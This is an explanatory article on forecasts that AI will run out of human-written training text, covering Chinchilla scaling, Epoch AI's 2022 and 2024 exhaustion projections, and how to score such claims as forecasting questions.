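# Forecasts that a shortage of training data will halt AI progress: their record and how to score them

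## Why a shortage of text might limit AI, and what the forecasts claim

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn most of their abilities from text written by people. Developers have improved these models largely by making them bigger and training them on more text, but the supply of text is finite. Since 2022, researchers, company executives and market analysts have forecast that developers will run out of it. Many also predict that AI progress will then level off, or that machine-written text will replace human writing.

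Several of these forecasts name a year, and some of those years have passed. The forecasts are still hard to check because "running out of data" can mean at least three different things, and one can happen without the others.

### How a language model learns from text

Before training, software splits the text into tokens, the units a model reads. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one, about 0.8 of an English word on average. The model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually follows more probable. The loss is the average error over many tokens, where the error for each is the negative logarithm of the probability the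 model gave to the right token. Lower loss tends to go with better performance on other tasks.

One complete run through a dataset is called a pass, or in research papers an "epoch". *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the classical studies of scaling assume a single pass, so every token the model processes is new to it. With more passes, the model processes more tokens than the dataset contains. For example, a model trained for four passes on 1 trillion distinct tokens processes 4 trillion tokens, but its dataset size is still 1 trillion.

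Training computation, or compute, is the number of arithmetic operations that a training run takes, in units of FLOP (floating-point operations). For a standard model it comes to roughly

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens processed. The 6 reflects the work per token: each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more when the procedure works out the correction.

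### The Chinchilla result

A developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between training a larger model on less text and a smaller model on more. Until 2022 most developers chose the larger model, following a 2020 analysis by Jared Kaplan and colleagues. It recommended that a developer with ten times the compute build a model 5.5 times as large but train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, yet both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

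Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, overturned that advice. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and used three methods to estimate which combination of model size and training tokens gave the lowest loss for a given amount of compute. By all three methods, size and tokens should grow in about equal proportion, so with ten times the compute, a model should be about 3.2 times larger and train on about 3.2 times as many tokens. They argued that the earlier estimate was wrong partly because Kaplan's team had not adapted the training schedule to the length of the run, which made training on less data look less effective than it was.

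They then tested the prediction on a full-sized model. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Gopher, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens using the same amount of compute. It beat Gopher on nearly every test, scoring 67.6 per cent against 60.0 on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects.

Chinchilla's ratio, 20 tokens per parameter, became the rule of thumb for compute-optimal training, the split between model size and data that gives the best model for a fixed amount of compute. Putting N = D/20 into the compute formula gives C = 6D²/20, and therefore

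D = √(20C/6)

Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP gives 1.4 trillion tokens, as expected. A budget of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP gives the square root of 1.67 × 10²⁹, or about 4 × 10¹⁴ (400 trillion) tokens, for a model of some 20 trillion parameters. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024), a paper from the research institute Epoch AI, arrives at the same two figures. It also estimates that the indexed web holds around 4 × 10¹⁴ tokens of usable public text, after removing low-quality text and allowing for some repetition.

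Under the 2020 advice, a shortage of text would not have been a concern. With Kaplan's exponent, tokens grow as compute to the power 0.27, so a budget of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 87,000 times Gopher's, would have required between 6 and 7 trillion tokens, up from Gopher's 300 billion. The table gives some of the requirements that Hoffmann and colleagues projected instead.

| Parameters | Compute (FLOP) | Tokens for compute-optimal training |
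|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.21 × 10²⁰ | 20.2 billion |
| 175 billion (the size of GPT-3) | 3.85 × 10²⁴ | 3.7 trillion |
| 1 trillion | 1.27 × 10²⁶ | 21.2 trillion |
| 10 trillion | 1.30 × 10²⁸ | 216.2 trillion |

Under this rule, GPT-3 would have needed about twelve times as much text as it was trained on. Hoffmann and colleagues noted that the projected amounts of data far exceeded what was then used to train models, and they called for larger, high-quality datasets.

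### Why data began to look scarce

A blogger who writes as nostalgebraist spelled out the consequence in July 2022, in an essay with the title "chinchilla's wild implications". The argument starts from the formula that Hoffmann's team had fitted to their losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that no model can avoid, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the penalty for having too few parameters, and B/D^β is the penalty for having seen too few tokens. With the fitted constants, nostalgebraist calculated that Gopher's penalty was 0.052 for size and 0.251 for data. Even an infinitely large Gopher would keep the 0.251 data penalty, which is slightly more than Chinchilla's two penalties combined (0.246). More text could therefore reduce the loss much more than additional parameters could. The essay was more cautious than its reputation suggests about whether enough text existed.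 nostalgebraist thought that general text might be running out but found the published literature too vague to settle the question. Epoch AI first tried to count the available text later that year.

Using the formula to predict a shortage of text assumes that a model trains on each token only once. D counts the tokens a model processes, which equals the number of distinct tokens only when the model makes a single pass. All the runs behind the Chinchilla rule stayed under one pass, so they provide no evidence of how well repeated text can stand in for new text. Xu and colleagues find that the formula fits poorly once the data repeat. It implies that a smaller dataset raises loss by the same amount for large and small models, but in their experiments, on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, the increase was greater for larger models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes more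 generally that the optimum depends on the whole experimental set-up behind the fitted law, not on compute alone.

Developers have also deliberately moved away from the 20-to-1 ratio. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is optimal only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget. A company that serves a model to millions of users also pays for computation every time the model answers, and a smaller model is cheaper to run. Developers therefore overtrain, which means training a smaller model on more data than is compute-optimal. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) notes that they rarely train the models they deploy at the Chinchilla ratio. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's Llama 3-70B was overtrained by a factor of ten, which means roughly 200 tokens per parameter. At the same compute, ten times the ratio takes √10, or about 3.2, times as many tokens, which would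 raise the worked example's 400 trillion tokens to 1.3 quadrillion. Overtraining therefore brings a shortage forward, and a forecast that assumes compute-optimal training will put the date too late if developers keep overtraining.

### Exhaustion, bottleneck and plateau

Exhaustion is the point at which the largest training dataset is as big as the data stock, which is all the text of a stated kind that exists and could be used for training. The definition compares two quantities of text and doesn't measure how good the models are. Epoch AI's best-known projection is a forecast of exhaustion. In *Will we run out of data?*, the shorter web version of their paper, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) expect developers to be using the full stock of public human text at some point between 2026 and 2032.

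A data bottleneck occurs when a lack of data, rather than computing power, limits further scaling. Running out of public text would cause one only if nothing could adequately substitute for new text. Possible substitutes include further passes over old text, private text, images and video, machine-generated text, and training methods that extract more from each token. Experiments will have to show how well these work, but Villalobos and colleagues themselves judged in 2024 that such techniques would probably overcome the bottleneck. They also report an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, of a 10 per cent chance that scaling could stagnate for lack of data. His estimate concerns a bottleneck, so the exhaustion of public text would not by itself prove or refute it.

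A developer can also run short of text for legal or commercial reasons, long before the total stock is used up. *Rethinking AI data*, an article on the OECD's AI website, describes developers who lack usable data while organisations hold large volumes in private databases.

A plateau is a lasting stop or marked slowdown in measured AI capabilities. A bottleneck leads to a plateau only if developers have no other route to capability gains. The loss formula shows one such route, since a developer with a fixed amount of text can still shrink the A/N^α penalty by enlarging the model. Epoch AI calls this undertraining. In a toy calculation with the dataset held at 300 trillion tokens, Villalobos and colleagues found that it could deliver gains equivalent to up to two further orders of magnitude of compute-optimal scaling. After that, loss levels off because B/D^β stays fixed. The formula therefore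 implies a plateau some distance beyond the point where text runs short, but only in loss and only for one way of training. It has no term for better algorithms, or for the further training in reasoning and problem-solving that developers give a model after its initial training on text.

Some experts have held one of these views without the next. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2024 that AI was reaching "peak data" because, as the technology site The Decoder quoted him, "we have but one internet". In the same talk, according to *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says* (Dastin, 2024), he predicted that reasoning capabilities would make the technology far less predictable, which suggests he did not expect progress to stop. A year later, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025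 interview* (2025), he called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and forecast a change of method, with an age of research starting in 2026.

Public debate often skips the premises. Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter* goes from the 2026–2032 projection to the suggestion that capability growth may be approaching a "structural ceiling". Yao (2026), in *大模型竞争进入下半场* ("The contest between large models enters its second half"), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, cites the same dates and then immediately states that adding parameters and compute no longer brings proportional gains. Researchers also skip the premises. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes a "data wall" that makes performance plateau despite longer training. This is defensible in context because the passage concerns repeated training on one fixed corpus, but a reader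 who sees the phrase elsewhere will take it as a claim about AI in general.

More careful versions separate the claim that data will run short from the claim that AI progress will slow. In 2022 Villalobos and colleagues wrote that data would become the main bottleneck if their assumptions held, and that a slowdown in AI progress might follow. According to the International AI Safety Report 2026, as quoted by the law firm Wiggin, a data bottleneck is one possible cause of a slowdown or plateau before 2030, but it is equally plausible that progress will continue at its current rate or accelerate.

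### The claim that synthetic data will dominate

Synthetic data is training data produced by a model or a simulation, including human text that a model has rewritten. Some forecasters, such as the research firm Gartner, predict that synthetic data will outweigh real-world data. Others link this prediction to human data running out. Elon Musk, for example, said in a livestream that AI training had used up practically all of human knowledge and that synthetic data was the only way to supplement it, according to TRT World's *Musk says all human knowledge for AI training already 'exhausted'*.

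This is a claim about the synthetic share, the fraction of a stated body of training data that is synthetic, and it can be true while the plateau claim is false. Synthetic data is a possible substitute for new text. If it works, developers will use a lot of it, and both the synthetic share and capabilities will rise. The share could also rise while human text remained plentiful, because generated material suited a particular purpose better. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues considered synthetic data reliably useful in mathematics and coding, but not yet much beyond them.

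Both claims could also come true together. Training successive models on one another's output can lose the rarer parts of the original data, an effect called model collapse, and developers with nothing better to train on might end up with a high synthetic share and models that stop improving. Mostly synthetic training data would therefore be consistent with either stagnation or continued progress, so a forecaster who predicts the share correctly should get no credit for a prediction about capabilities.

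## How Epoch AI projected the year in which text runs out

Epoch AI has published two full projections of the year in which developers will have used up human-written text, one in October 2022 and one in June 2024. For both, the researchers estimated the size and growth rate of the stock of text and of the datasets that developers train on, then calculated when the datasets would become as large as the stock. Datasets grow much faster than the stock, so they will eventually catch up if the trends hold. For text good enough to train on, the median year was 2024 in the first projection and 2028 in the second.

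### The 2022 model

To estimate all digital text, Villalobos and colleagues built five models. For the first, they assumed that a person speaks 5,000 to 20,000 words a day and that digital devices record 0.5 to 50 per cent of them. For the second, they multiplied the number of internet users by 10,000 to 100,000 words a year. For the third, they added up tweets, blog posts and the speech in YouTube videos, assumed that these make up 5 to 40 per cent of the internet, and got 8.9 trillion to 110 trillion new words a year. The last two used the number of indexed websites and the new text in each monthly release of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. These estimates are very rough, and the website method alone gave a range of 10 trillion to 1,000 trillion words.

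Epoch called this total "low-quality" text and separately estimated the high-quality text that developers then preferred, which was books, scientific papers, code and selected web pages. It inferred the amount of web text from the make-up of three training collections: The Pile, an open dataset; MassiveText, which DeepMind had used for Gopher; and the data behind Google's PaLM model. Books, papers and code accounted for 30 to 50 per cent of such collections. Epoch put the world's digitised books at 0.62 trillion to 1.8 trillion words, its papers at 0.6 trillion to 1 trillion, and its public code at the equivalent of 0.32 trillion to 4.2 trillion. The midpoints of these ranges add up to about 4.3 trillion words. If that is 40 per cent of all high-quality text, the total is about 11 trillion words. Epoch's own calculation gave 9 trillion words (about 11 trillion tokens), with a range from 4.6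 trillion to 17 trillion words.

Epoch AI drew two curves for the growth of datasets. The first extended the historical trend. The paper's web summary, *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), warned that this was likely to mislead, because an abnormally large rise in compute had driven the trend over the previous decade. The second curve therefore started from a projection of available compute and used the Chinchilla rule to calculate how much data that compute would call for. The table gives the median year in which each curve meets each stock, with the 90 per cent interval in brackets. If the model is right, that interval should include the true year nine times out of ten.

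| Stock | Historical trend in datasets | Datasets derived from compute |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality text | 2024.5 [2023.5, 2025.7] | 2024.1 [2023.2, 2025.3] |
| Low-quality text | 2032.4 [2028.4, 2039.2] | 2040.5 [2034.6, 2048.9] |
| Images | 2046 [2037, 2062.8] | 2038.8 [2032, 2049.8] |

The years are decimals, so 2024.5 means the middle of 2024. For high-quality text the two methods agree to within half a year, but this is weak evidence that either is right, because the crossing was less than two years away and the curves had little time to diverge. For low-quality text the medians are eight years apart. The headline statements are less precise than the table. The summary puts the exhaustion of high-quality text "before 2026", which matches the upper ends of the intervals rather than the medians. It gives 2030 to 2050 for low-quality text, while the paper's conclusion gives 2030 to 2040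 for language data.

The table covers only when text runs out. Villalobos and colleagues separately estimated about a 20 per cent chance that the growth of training compute would slow significantly by 2040 for lack of data. They got this figure by polling some of their co-workers, not from the model, and taking the geometric mean of the answers, which for two answers is the square root of their product. The geometric mean is lower than the ordinary average whenever people disagree. For example, answers of 10 and 40 per cent have a geometric mean of 20 per cent and an average of 25. The result also depends on how the question is worded. If the same two people were asked for the chance of no slowdown, their answers would be 90 and 60 per cent, and the geometric mean would be 73 per cent, not 80. The estimate is therefore a rough summary of opinion, but it shows that the team could expect high-quality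 text to run out within three years and still think a lasting slowdown unlikely.

### The 2024 model

The second paper dropped the separate stock of high-quality text and started from the indexed web, meaning the pages that search engines list. Villalobos and colleagues calculated its size in tokens as

S(y) = N × B × T × (1 + g)^(y − 2024)

where N is the number of web pages, B the bytes of plain text on an average page, T the number of tokens per byte, g the annual growth rate and y the year.

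N, the number of pages in Google's index, is the hardest of these to estimate because Google does not publish it. Epoch AI took 100 words whose frequency it knew from a large sample of web text, looked up how many results Google reported for each, and used the two figures to calculate the size of the index. For example, if a word appears on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results, the index holds about 250 billion pages. Epoch's median estimate was also 250 billion, with a 95 per cent interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. The estimate depends on which Google count is used. Epoch used the figures that Google supplies to software developers, but Google's ordinary search page showed about half as many results for the same words.

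An average page in Common Crawl holds about 7,000 bytes of text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. Multiplying the central values gives 250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes per page × 0.25 tokens per byte, or about 440 trillion tokens. The published estimate is 510 trillion, with a 95 per cent interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. It is probably higher because it comes from a simulation that draws each factor at random from a lopsided range. Epoch settled on growth of 0 to 10 per cent a year after finding that Google's index had stayed about the same size for a decade while the number of internet users rose. As a cross-check, Epoch estimated that internet users have uploaded 3,100 trillion tokens in total, which it treated as an upper bound because the figure includes text on closed platforms.

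Two adjustments turn the raw 510 trillion into the effective stock, which excludes poor text and includes useful repetition. Villalobos and colleagues judged that developers can use 10 to 40 per cent of deduplicated web text without losing much performance. They based this partly on an experiment by Max Marion and colleagues, who filtered Common Crawl down to a fifth of its size and then got the best model by training on half of what remained. The adjustment for repetition relied on experiments by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, which suggested that many passes over a dataset can be worth at most 3 to 15 times as much as a single pass. Villalobos and colleagues considered 15 unrealistic because reaching it would take a very large number of inefficient passes, so they lowered the upper limit to 5.

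Keeping 20 per cent of the text and multiplying by 3 for repetition gives 510 trillion × 0.2 × 3, or 306 trillion tokens. The published effective stock is about 300 trillion, with a 90 per cent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The paper's figure of 400 trillion tokens for the crossing year is compatible with this, because growth of up to 10 per cent a year would raise the stock from 300 trillion to as much as 440 trillion by 2028.

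On the demand side, the authors again used two curves. The historical one rests on about 80 language models from papers published between 2010 and 2024, whose datasets grew 2.4-fold a year, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.9-fold to 3-fold. The largest datasets of 2024 contained around 10 trillion tokens, which gives

D(y) = 10 trillion × 2.4^(y − 2024)

Datasets have to grow 30-fold to reach 300 trillion. That takes ln 30 / ln 2.4 = 3.9 years, so they would reach it at the end of 2027 or the start of 2028.

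The other curve derives dataset size from projected compute, because developers need more computing power to keep enlarging datasets, even if text is plentiful. Under the Chinchilla rule, the number of tokens grows with the square root of compute. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, estimates that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, compute-optimal datasets grow 2- to 2.2-fold a year, slightly slower than the historical trend.

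The final projection weights the two curves equally, so the probability that text runs out by a given year is the average of the probabilities under each curve. Any disagreement between the curves widens the interval. The median is 2028 and the 80 per cent interval runs from 2026 to 2032. Fast-growing demand keeps this interval fairly narrow, even though the model's estimate of the stock spans a factor of ten. When datasets grow 2.4-fold a year, a tenfold error in the stock moves the date by only 2.6 years.

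The effective stock includes the value of repeated training, so a developer could train on every usable page once and still be well short of it. If repetition triples the value of the text, the usable text contains only about 100 trillion distinct tokens. On the historical curve, datasets reach that size about 15 months before the projected exhaustion date.

To find out how much overtraining would pay, Villalobos and colleagues modelled a company that chooses its model size and dataset to maximise profit. Measured in units of compute, the profit is

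I × (P − 2N) − 6 × N × D

As in the compute formula, N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. I is the number of tokens the company sells to its users, and P is the price of each. Producing one token takes 2N floating-point operations, and training takes 6ND. Users buy more when the price falls or the model improves, and two more parameters set how strongly they respond. The authors tried several values for these two parameters but did not measure them. When users respond only weakly to price, the most profitable policy is close to compute-optimal. With stronger responses, it is more profitable to overtrain by a factor of 5, or even by about 100.

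Villalobos and colleagues projected that developers would fully use the stock by 2027 with fivefold overtraining and by 2025 with hundredfold. A short calculation reproduces both dates. Under the square-root rule, fivefold overtraining requires 2.2 times as much data and hundredfold requires 10 times as much. If datasets grow 2.2-fold a year, those increases equal one year and 2.9 years of growth. By the same reasoning, the tenfold overtraining of Llama 3-70B brings exhaustion forward by about a year and a half, to between mid-2026 and mid-2027.

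The model leaves out text that is not public. In their appendix, Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed platforms such as Facebook and messaging services such as WhatsApp each hold roughly a quadrillion (1,000 trillion) tokens. Adding this text would delay a data bottleneck by only about a year and a half. They doubted that developers could use much of it, because training on it would violate users' privacy and probably provoke lawsuits, and because competing companies each hold a part of it.

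### Why the date moved by four years

In April 2024, Quach (2024) reported in *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* that Stanford University's AI Index had just reprinted Epoch AI's projection that the largest models could run out of new text by the end of that year. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director and a co-author of both papers, told her that a revision was coming and that there would still be enough public text "five or six years from now". He explained that his team had become less sure that models needed high-quality text.

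In the revision, Villalobos and colleagues based the later date on two experimental results from 2023. Guilherme Penedo and colleagues had shown that carefully filtered web text can produce better models than curated collections of books and papers. Since web text is far more abundant, this raised the estimated stock of high-quality text fivefold. Muennighoff's experiments on repeated passes added a further factor of two to five, making the stock 10 to 25 times as large in total. At 2.4-fold growth a year, developers take 2.6 to 3.7 years longer to use up the larger stock, which accounts for most of the shift from 2024 to 2028.

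A difference in language coverage may also have contributed. The 2022 summary describes its text stock as English, whereas the 2024 model covers the whole indexed web, and only about 45 per cent of the pages in Common Crawl are in English. Epoch AI does not list this among its reasons, so it is hard to tell how much it mattered.

The 2022 model was much more accurate about demand than supply. It projected that datasets would reach about 11 trillion tokens in 2024, close to the 2024 paper's figure of around 10 trillion for the largest datasets that year. The mistake was to treat that amount as all the good text available.

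Epoch AI could have foreseen part of this mistake, and to some extent it did. Its November 2022 summary mentions possible "quantity-quality tradeoffs" and learned methods for extracting high-quality data from low-quality sources, which is close to what Penedo's team later did. The stock estimate did not allow for this possibility. It divided the volume of books, papers and code by their share of existing datasets, so the supply of those scarce sources limited the total. With a share of 30 to 50 per cent, the estimate could include at most about 2.3 times as much other text as books, papers and code, however much good text the web contained. Epoch AI's own estimates of all text were much larger, so it had reason to test what would happen if developers changed the mix.

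The effect of training on the same text more than once was harder to anticipate. The 2022 summary predicts gains in data efficiency but does not mention repeated passes, and Muennighoff and colleagues did not measure their effect until 2023.

The intervals account for neither possibility. The range from 2023.5 to 2025.7 reflects uncertainty about the model's inputs and assumes the model itself is sound. Villalobos and colleagues wrote that uncertainty about the model was very high, and they described data efficiency and the effect of data quality as crucial but too poorly understood to forecast in detail. They still printed intervals about two years wide, so anyone who read only the table would have greatly overestimated their confidence.

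### What the authors did not claim

Both papers make their projections conditional on current trends. According to the 2022 summary, all its conclusions rest on the "unrealistic assumptions" that trends in the use and production of data will continue and that no major innovation in data efficiency will arrive. The 2024 projection applies only if current trends in model development continue. These conditions make both projections harder to refute. If text becomes scarce and expensive, developers may slow the growth of their datasets, and the curves will then cross later than projected or not at all. A defender could then argue that the forecast never applied because the trend had not continued.

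Villalobos and colleagues did not expect AI progress to end when the text ran out. In 2024 they were confident in substitutes for new text because leading laboratories spent far more on computing power than on data, and they expected this to reverse if data became the bottleneck. They acknowledged that the evidence for their optimism was thin. Better algorithms were reducing the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of about 2.5 a year, but nobody knew how much of that came from using less data. They calculated that their fallback, undertraining, could sustain progress for another three to six years, at a decreasing rate and with 100 to 1,000 times the compute.

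The authors sometimes sounded more worried in public. Fortune (2024) reported that Tamay Besiroglu, another co-author of both papers, compared the use of human writing to a "literal gold rush" that depletes a finite resource. He added that the field might have difficulty maintaining its pace once the reserves were gone, but he gave no date or probability for this.

### Restatements since 2024

Epoch AI has restated the 2024 projection several times but does not appear to have replaced it. In late November 2026, the newest items on its *AI scaling* page, dating back to April, covered chips, data centres and the cost of running models. None gave a new estimate of the text stock.

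In a follow-up report later in 2024, Epoch AI examined whether scaling could continue to 2030, this time counting images, video and audio as well as text. It estimated that developers would have the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens available by then. It described the indexed web as about 500 trillion words, whereas its June paper had given 510 trillion tokens. The change of unit is probably a slip, but taken literally it would add a quarter to the stock. According to The Decoder, data was the most uncertain of the constraints in the report, and text alone would run short in about five years.

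In its 2025 report on AI in 2030, Epoch AI keeps its estimate of the stock of text at 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens and still expects that the largest training runs could use all of it before 2030, especially with overtraining. Under the heading "Data won't run out by 2030, although human-generated text might", it argues that images, video and audio might enlarge the public stock of data tenfold or more, and that synthetic data could cover any remaining shortfall.

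The report also explains why human text datasets may not keep growing at the old rate. Developers are putting more of their compute into training models to reason, which needs little human text. For DeepSeek's R1 model, the report cites an estimate that tens of millions of tokens of human data led to trillions of generated tokens. If this shift continues, text will run out later, even if the stock is the same size. In its review of 2025, Epoch AI concluded that every bottleneck to scaling it had examined could probably be overcome.

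Epoch AI has published three different rates for the growth of datasets: 2.4-fold a year in its 2024 paper, 2.7-fold in its 2025 report, and 3.7-fold on a separate page about dataset trends. If datasets start from 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and the effective stock is 300 trillion, the stock runs out at the end of 2027 at the lowest rate and in the middle of 2026 at the highest.

Training compute provides another check on the timetable, since the 2024 model expects text to run out when a compute-optimal training run reaches 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. In July 2026 Epoch AI listed Grok 4, which xAI had released a year earlier, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or a hundredth of that amount. At the fivefold annual growth reported on the same page, a hundredfold increase takes 2.9 years. Counting from Grok 4's release puts exhaustion in mid-2028, as projected. If no developer had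 trained anything larger by July 2026, counting from that date puts it in mid-2029.

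## How to turn a claim about data into a question with an answer

Epoch AI's 2022 projection reached the public as the claim that AI will run out of data by 2026. Nobody can score that claim as it stands because it doesn't specify which data, how much of it developers must use, when "by 2026" ends or who decides. To turn it into a question, a scorer should first find the earliest dated wording and decide whether it concerns exhaustion, a bottleneck or a plateau. The scorer should then fix the kind of data, the threshold, the deadline and the source that settles the answer. If the forecast is conditional, the question must also state what happens if the condition fails. The scorer should do all of this before looking at the outcome.

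### Finding the forecast and fixing its terms

Later versions of a forecast differ from the original. The headline of The Conversation's *Researchers warn we could run out of data to train AI* gives 2026 as the year by which "data" could run out, but the article limits this to high-quality text, and only if training trends continue. Palazzolo, in *Are We Running Out of Training Data?*, followed Stanford's AI Index and gave the deadline as 2024. After Epoch AI revised its range to between 2026 and 2032, the headline of PBS's *AI gold rush for chatbot training data could run out* gave only the first year, with the words "as early as 2026". A scorer who collected such articles would count two projections as several and grade the researchers on deadlines that editors had chosen.

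Even the original source of a claim can give several deadlines. In their 2022 paper, Villalobos and colleagues expected high-quality text to run out "likely before 2026" in the abstract, "between 2023 and 2027" in the key takeaways, and "almost surely" before 2027 in the analysis. These statements express different degrees of confidence, so they would receive different scores. The paper's table of medians and intervals is the best basis for a numerical score, but the abstract is fairer for scoring the popular claim because the press repeated that version.

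The wording also determines which of the three claims is being made. According to Fortune, Epoch AI's Tamay Besiroglu told reporters in June 2024 that there was "a serious bottleneck" because developers who hit the limits of their data can no longer scale up models efficiently, a claim that a count of tokens cannot test.

Small changes in the terms can reverse an answer. *Will a 100 trillion parameter deep learning model be trained before 2026?* (Barnett, 2020), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, resolved as Yes in March 2022. In late 2025, forecasters still gave only a 15 per cent chance to a similar question about a "dense" model, one that uses all its parameters on every token. Forecasts about text also depend on the definition of "high-quality". Villalobos and colleagues defined it as text that has passed some filter for usefulness, such as peer review or readers' votes. If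 a scorer counts software-filtered web pages as high-quality when measuring what developers used, the scorer must also count them in the stock, and the 2022 estimate of that stock is then far too small.

Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* requires absolute dates for deadlines. "By 2026" could mean before 1 January or up to 31 December of that year, and at 2.4-fold annual growth, the largest dataset would more than double between those dates.

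The choice of source needs similar care. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether restaurants would regularly sell cultured meat. By late 2021 the two sides needed an arbiter to decide what "regularly", "sell" and "restaurant" meant. With training data, the usual problem is that developers publish too little. Willison (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab trained its Inkling model on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video, a total that does not separate out the text. The question should therefore include a default answer for missing figures. It should also specify what happens if the source changes its method. A comment on *Systematizing Epistemics*, an essay about resolving forecasts, suggests using the last value published under the old method. In *How to write forecasting questions*, beza1e1 recommends writing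 separate rules for Yes, No and void. Writing out the rule for No, even if it seems redundant, exposes cases that fall between Yes and No.

Anyone who writes a question today about a forecast from 2022 already knows roughly what happened, which can bias the question. The best protection is to take every number in the question from the forecast itself or from a trend that ended before the period the question covers, and to show how the answer changes under other reasonable choices.

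### One sentence, three questions

The table turns "we will run out of data by 2026" into three questions, where "by 2026" means "before 1 January 2026". The plateau question uses the time horizon published by the research organisation METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts.

| Claim | Question | Threshold for Yes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
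| Exhaustion | Did a developer train a language model on as much text as the 2022 estimate of the high-quality stock? | 13 trillion distinct tokens | Developers' technical reports |
| Bottleneck | Did developers report that data limited their largest model more than compute did? | Two of the five developers with the largest known training runs | Statements on the record by their staff |
| Plateau | Did the capabilities of the best models grow much more slowly during 2025? | Longest time horizon at the end of the year less than twice that at the start | METR's published measurements |

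The exhaustion threshold is the 2022 estimate of 9 trillion words, or 11 trillion tokens, plus three years of growth at the 4 to 5 per cent a year that Villalobos and colleagues assumed. The plateau threshold is based on the trend up to 2024, when the time horizon doubled about every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. A year without one doubling would therefore be a marked slowdown. The bottleneck threshold is a judgement. The question requires two developers because one might have problems that others don't share.

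On exhaustion, the sentence is probably true. Meta's largest Llama 3 model was trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens, according to *Will there be a more sample-efficient pretraining algorithm than next token prediction*, a question on the play-money prediction market Manifold. That passes the threshold if nearly all the tokens were distinct and if filtered web text counts. The top of the 2022 range would be about 25 trillion tokens by 2026, so a scorer using that figure would need to find a larger dataset. Llama 3's total is a twentieth of the 300 trillion tokens in Epoch AI's 2024 estimate.

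The claim is false if it means that AI progress has plateaued. According to the METR figures that traders quote in Manifold's *Will the METR long-horizons have a >6 month doubling time*, OpenAI's o3 model had doubled the time horizon of its predecessor, o1, by April 2025.

The evidence for a bottleneck is thinner. According to SAP's *GenAI running on empty*, Pablo Villalobos recalled a podcast in which OpenAI researchers said a lack of fresh data constrained GPT-4.5 more than computing power did. This account is second-hand and covers only one developer, while the question requires two. People could therefore agree on all these facts and still disagree about whether the sentence was right.

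If instead a shortage of chips or electricity stopped progress while text remained plentiful, the plateau question would resolve as Yes and the exhaustion question as No, and a forecaster who blamed data would deserve no credit. Asking several questions also helps because the questions that are easiest to settle are often not the ones that matter most. *Improving judgments of existential risk*, a paper on forecasting tournaments, recommends a portfolio of questions for this reason.

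A scorer must also specify the calculation in advance. The Manifold question about METR asked whether the doubling time would exceed six months for at least a four-month stretch before 2026. It gave a number and a source, but traders still argued over the answer. One calculated a doubling time of 6.5 months from the growth between o3 and GPT-5, which were released less than four months apart, and concluded that the answer was Yes. Another argued for No because GPT-5 had more than doubled the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released less than six months earlier. On 30 November 2025, when most of the results were in and traders had already bet on both readings, the question's author chose a six-month comparison and apologised for not having specified the mathematics.

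Benchmark scores are another way to define a plateau. Khoja, in *AI and Its Consequences*, stated the view that there would be no "wall" partly as a forecast, giving an 85 per cent chance that an AI system would score above 90 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, by the end of August 2026. This works as a test of continued progress but less well as a test of a plateau, because scores also stop rising once models solve nearly all the problems in a benchmark.

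### Forecasts that hold only if trends continue

Epoch AI made both of its projections conditional on current trends. One option is to void such a forecast when the trend breaks, so that the forecaster neither gains nor loses, but this requires defining a break. In the 2022 paper, Villalobos and colleagues estimated that language datasets doubled every 15.8 months, with an interval from 11.2 to 20.9 months. Starting from 2 trillion words in October 2022, the largest dataset would reach 9 trillion to 27 trillion tokens by the end of 2025. Faster growth would also break the trend, but it would only bring exhaustion forward, so the forecast should lapse only if the largest dataset is below 9 trillion tokens. Llama 3's training dataset is larger than that, so the forecast remains in force.

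Voiding a forecast if the trend stops is fair to forecasters in one respect, since they made no claim about that case. But a shortage of text may itself stop the trend, as it does in the 2022 paper's charts, where datasets grow much more slowly once they reach the size of the stock. Voiding the forecast would then discard the outcome the model predicted.

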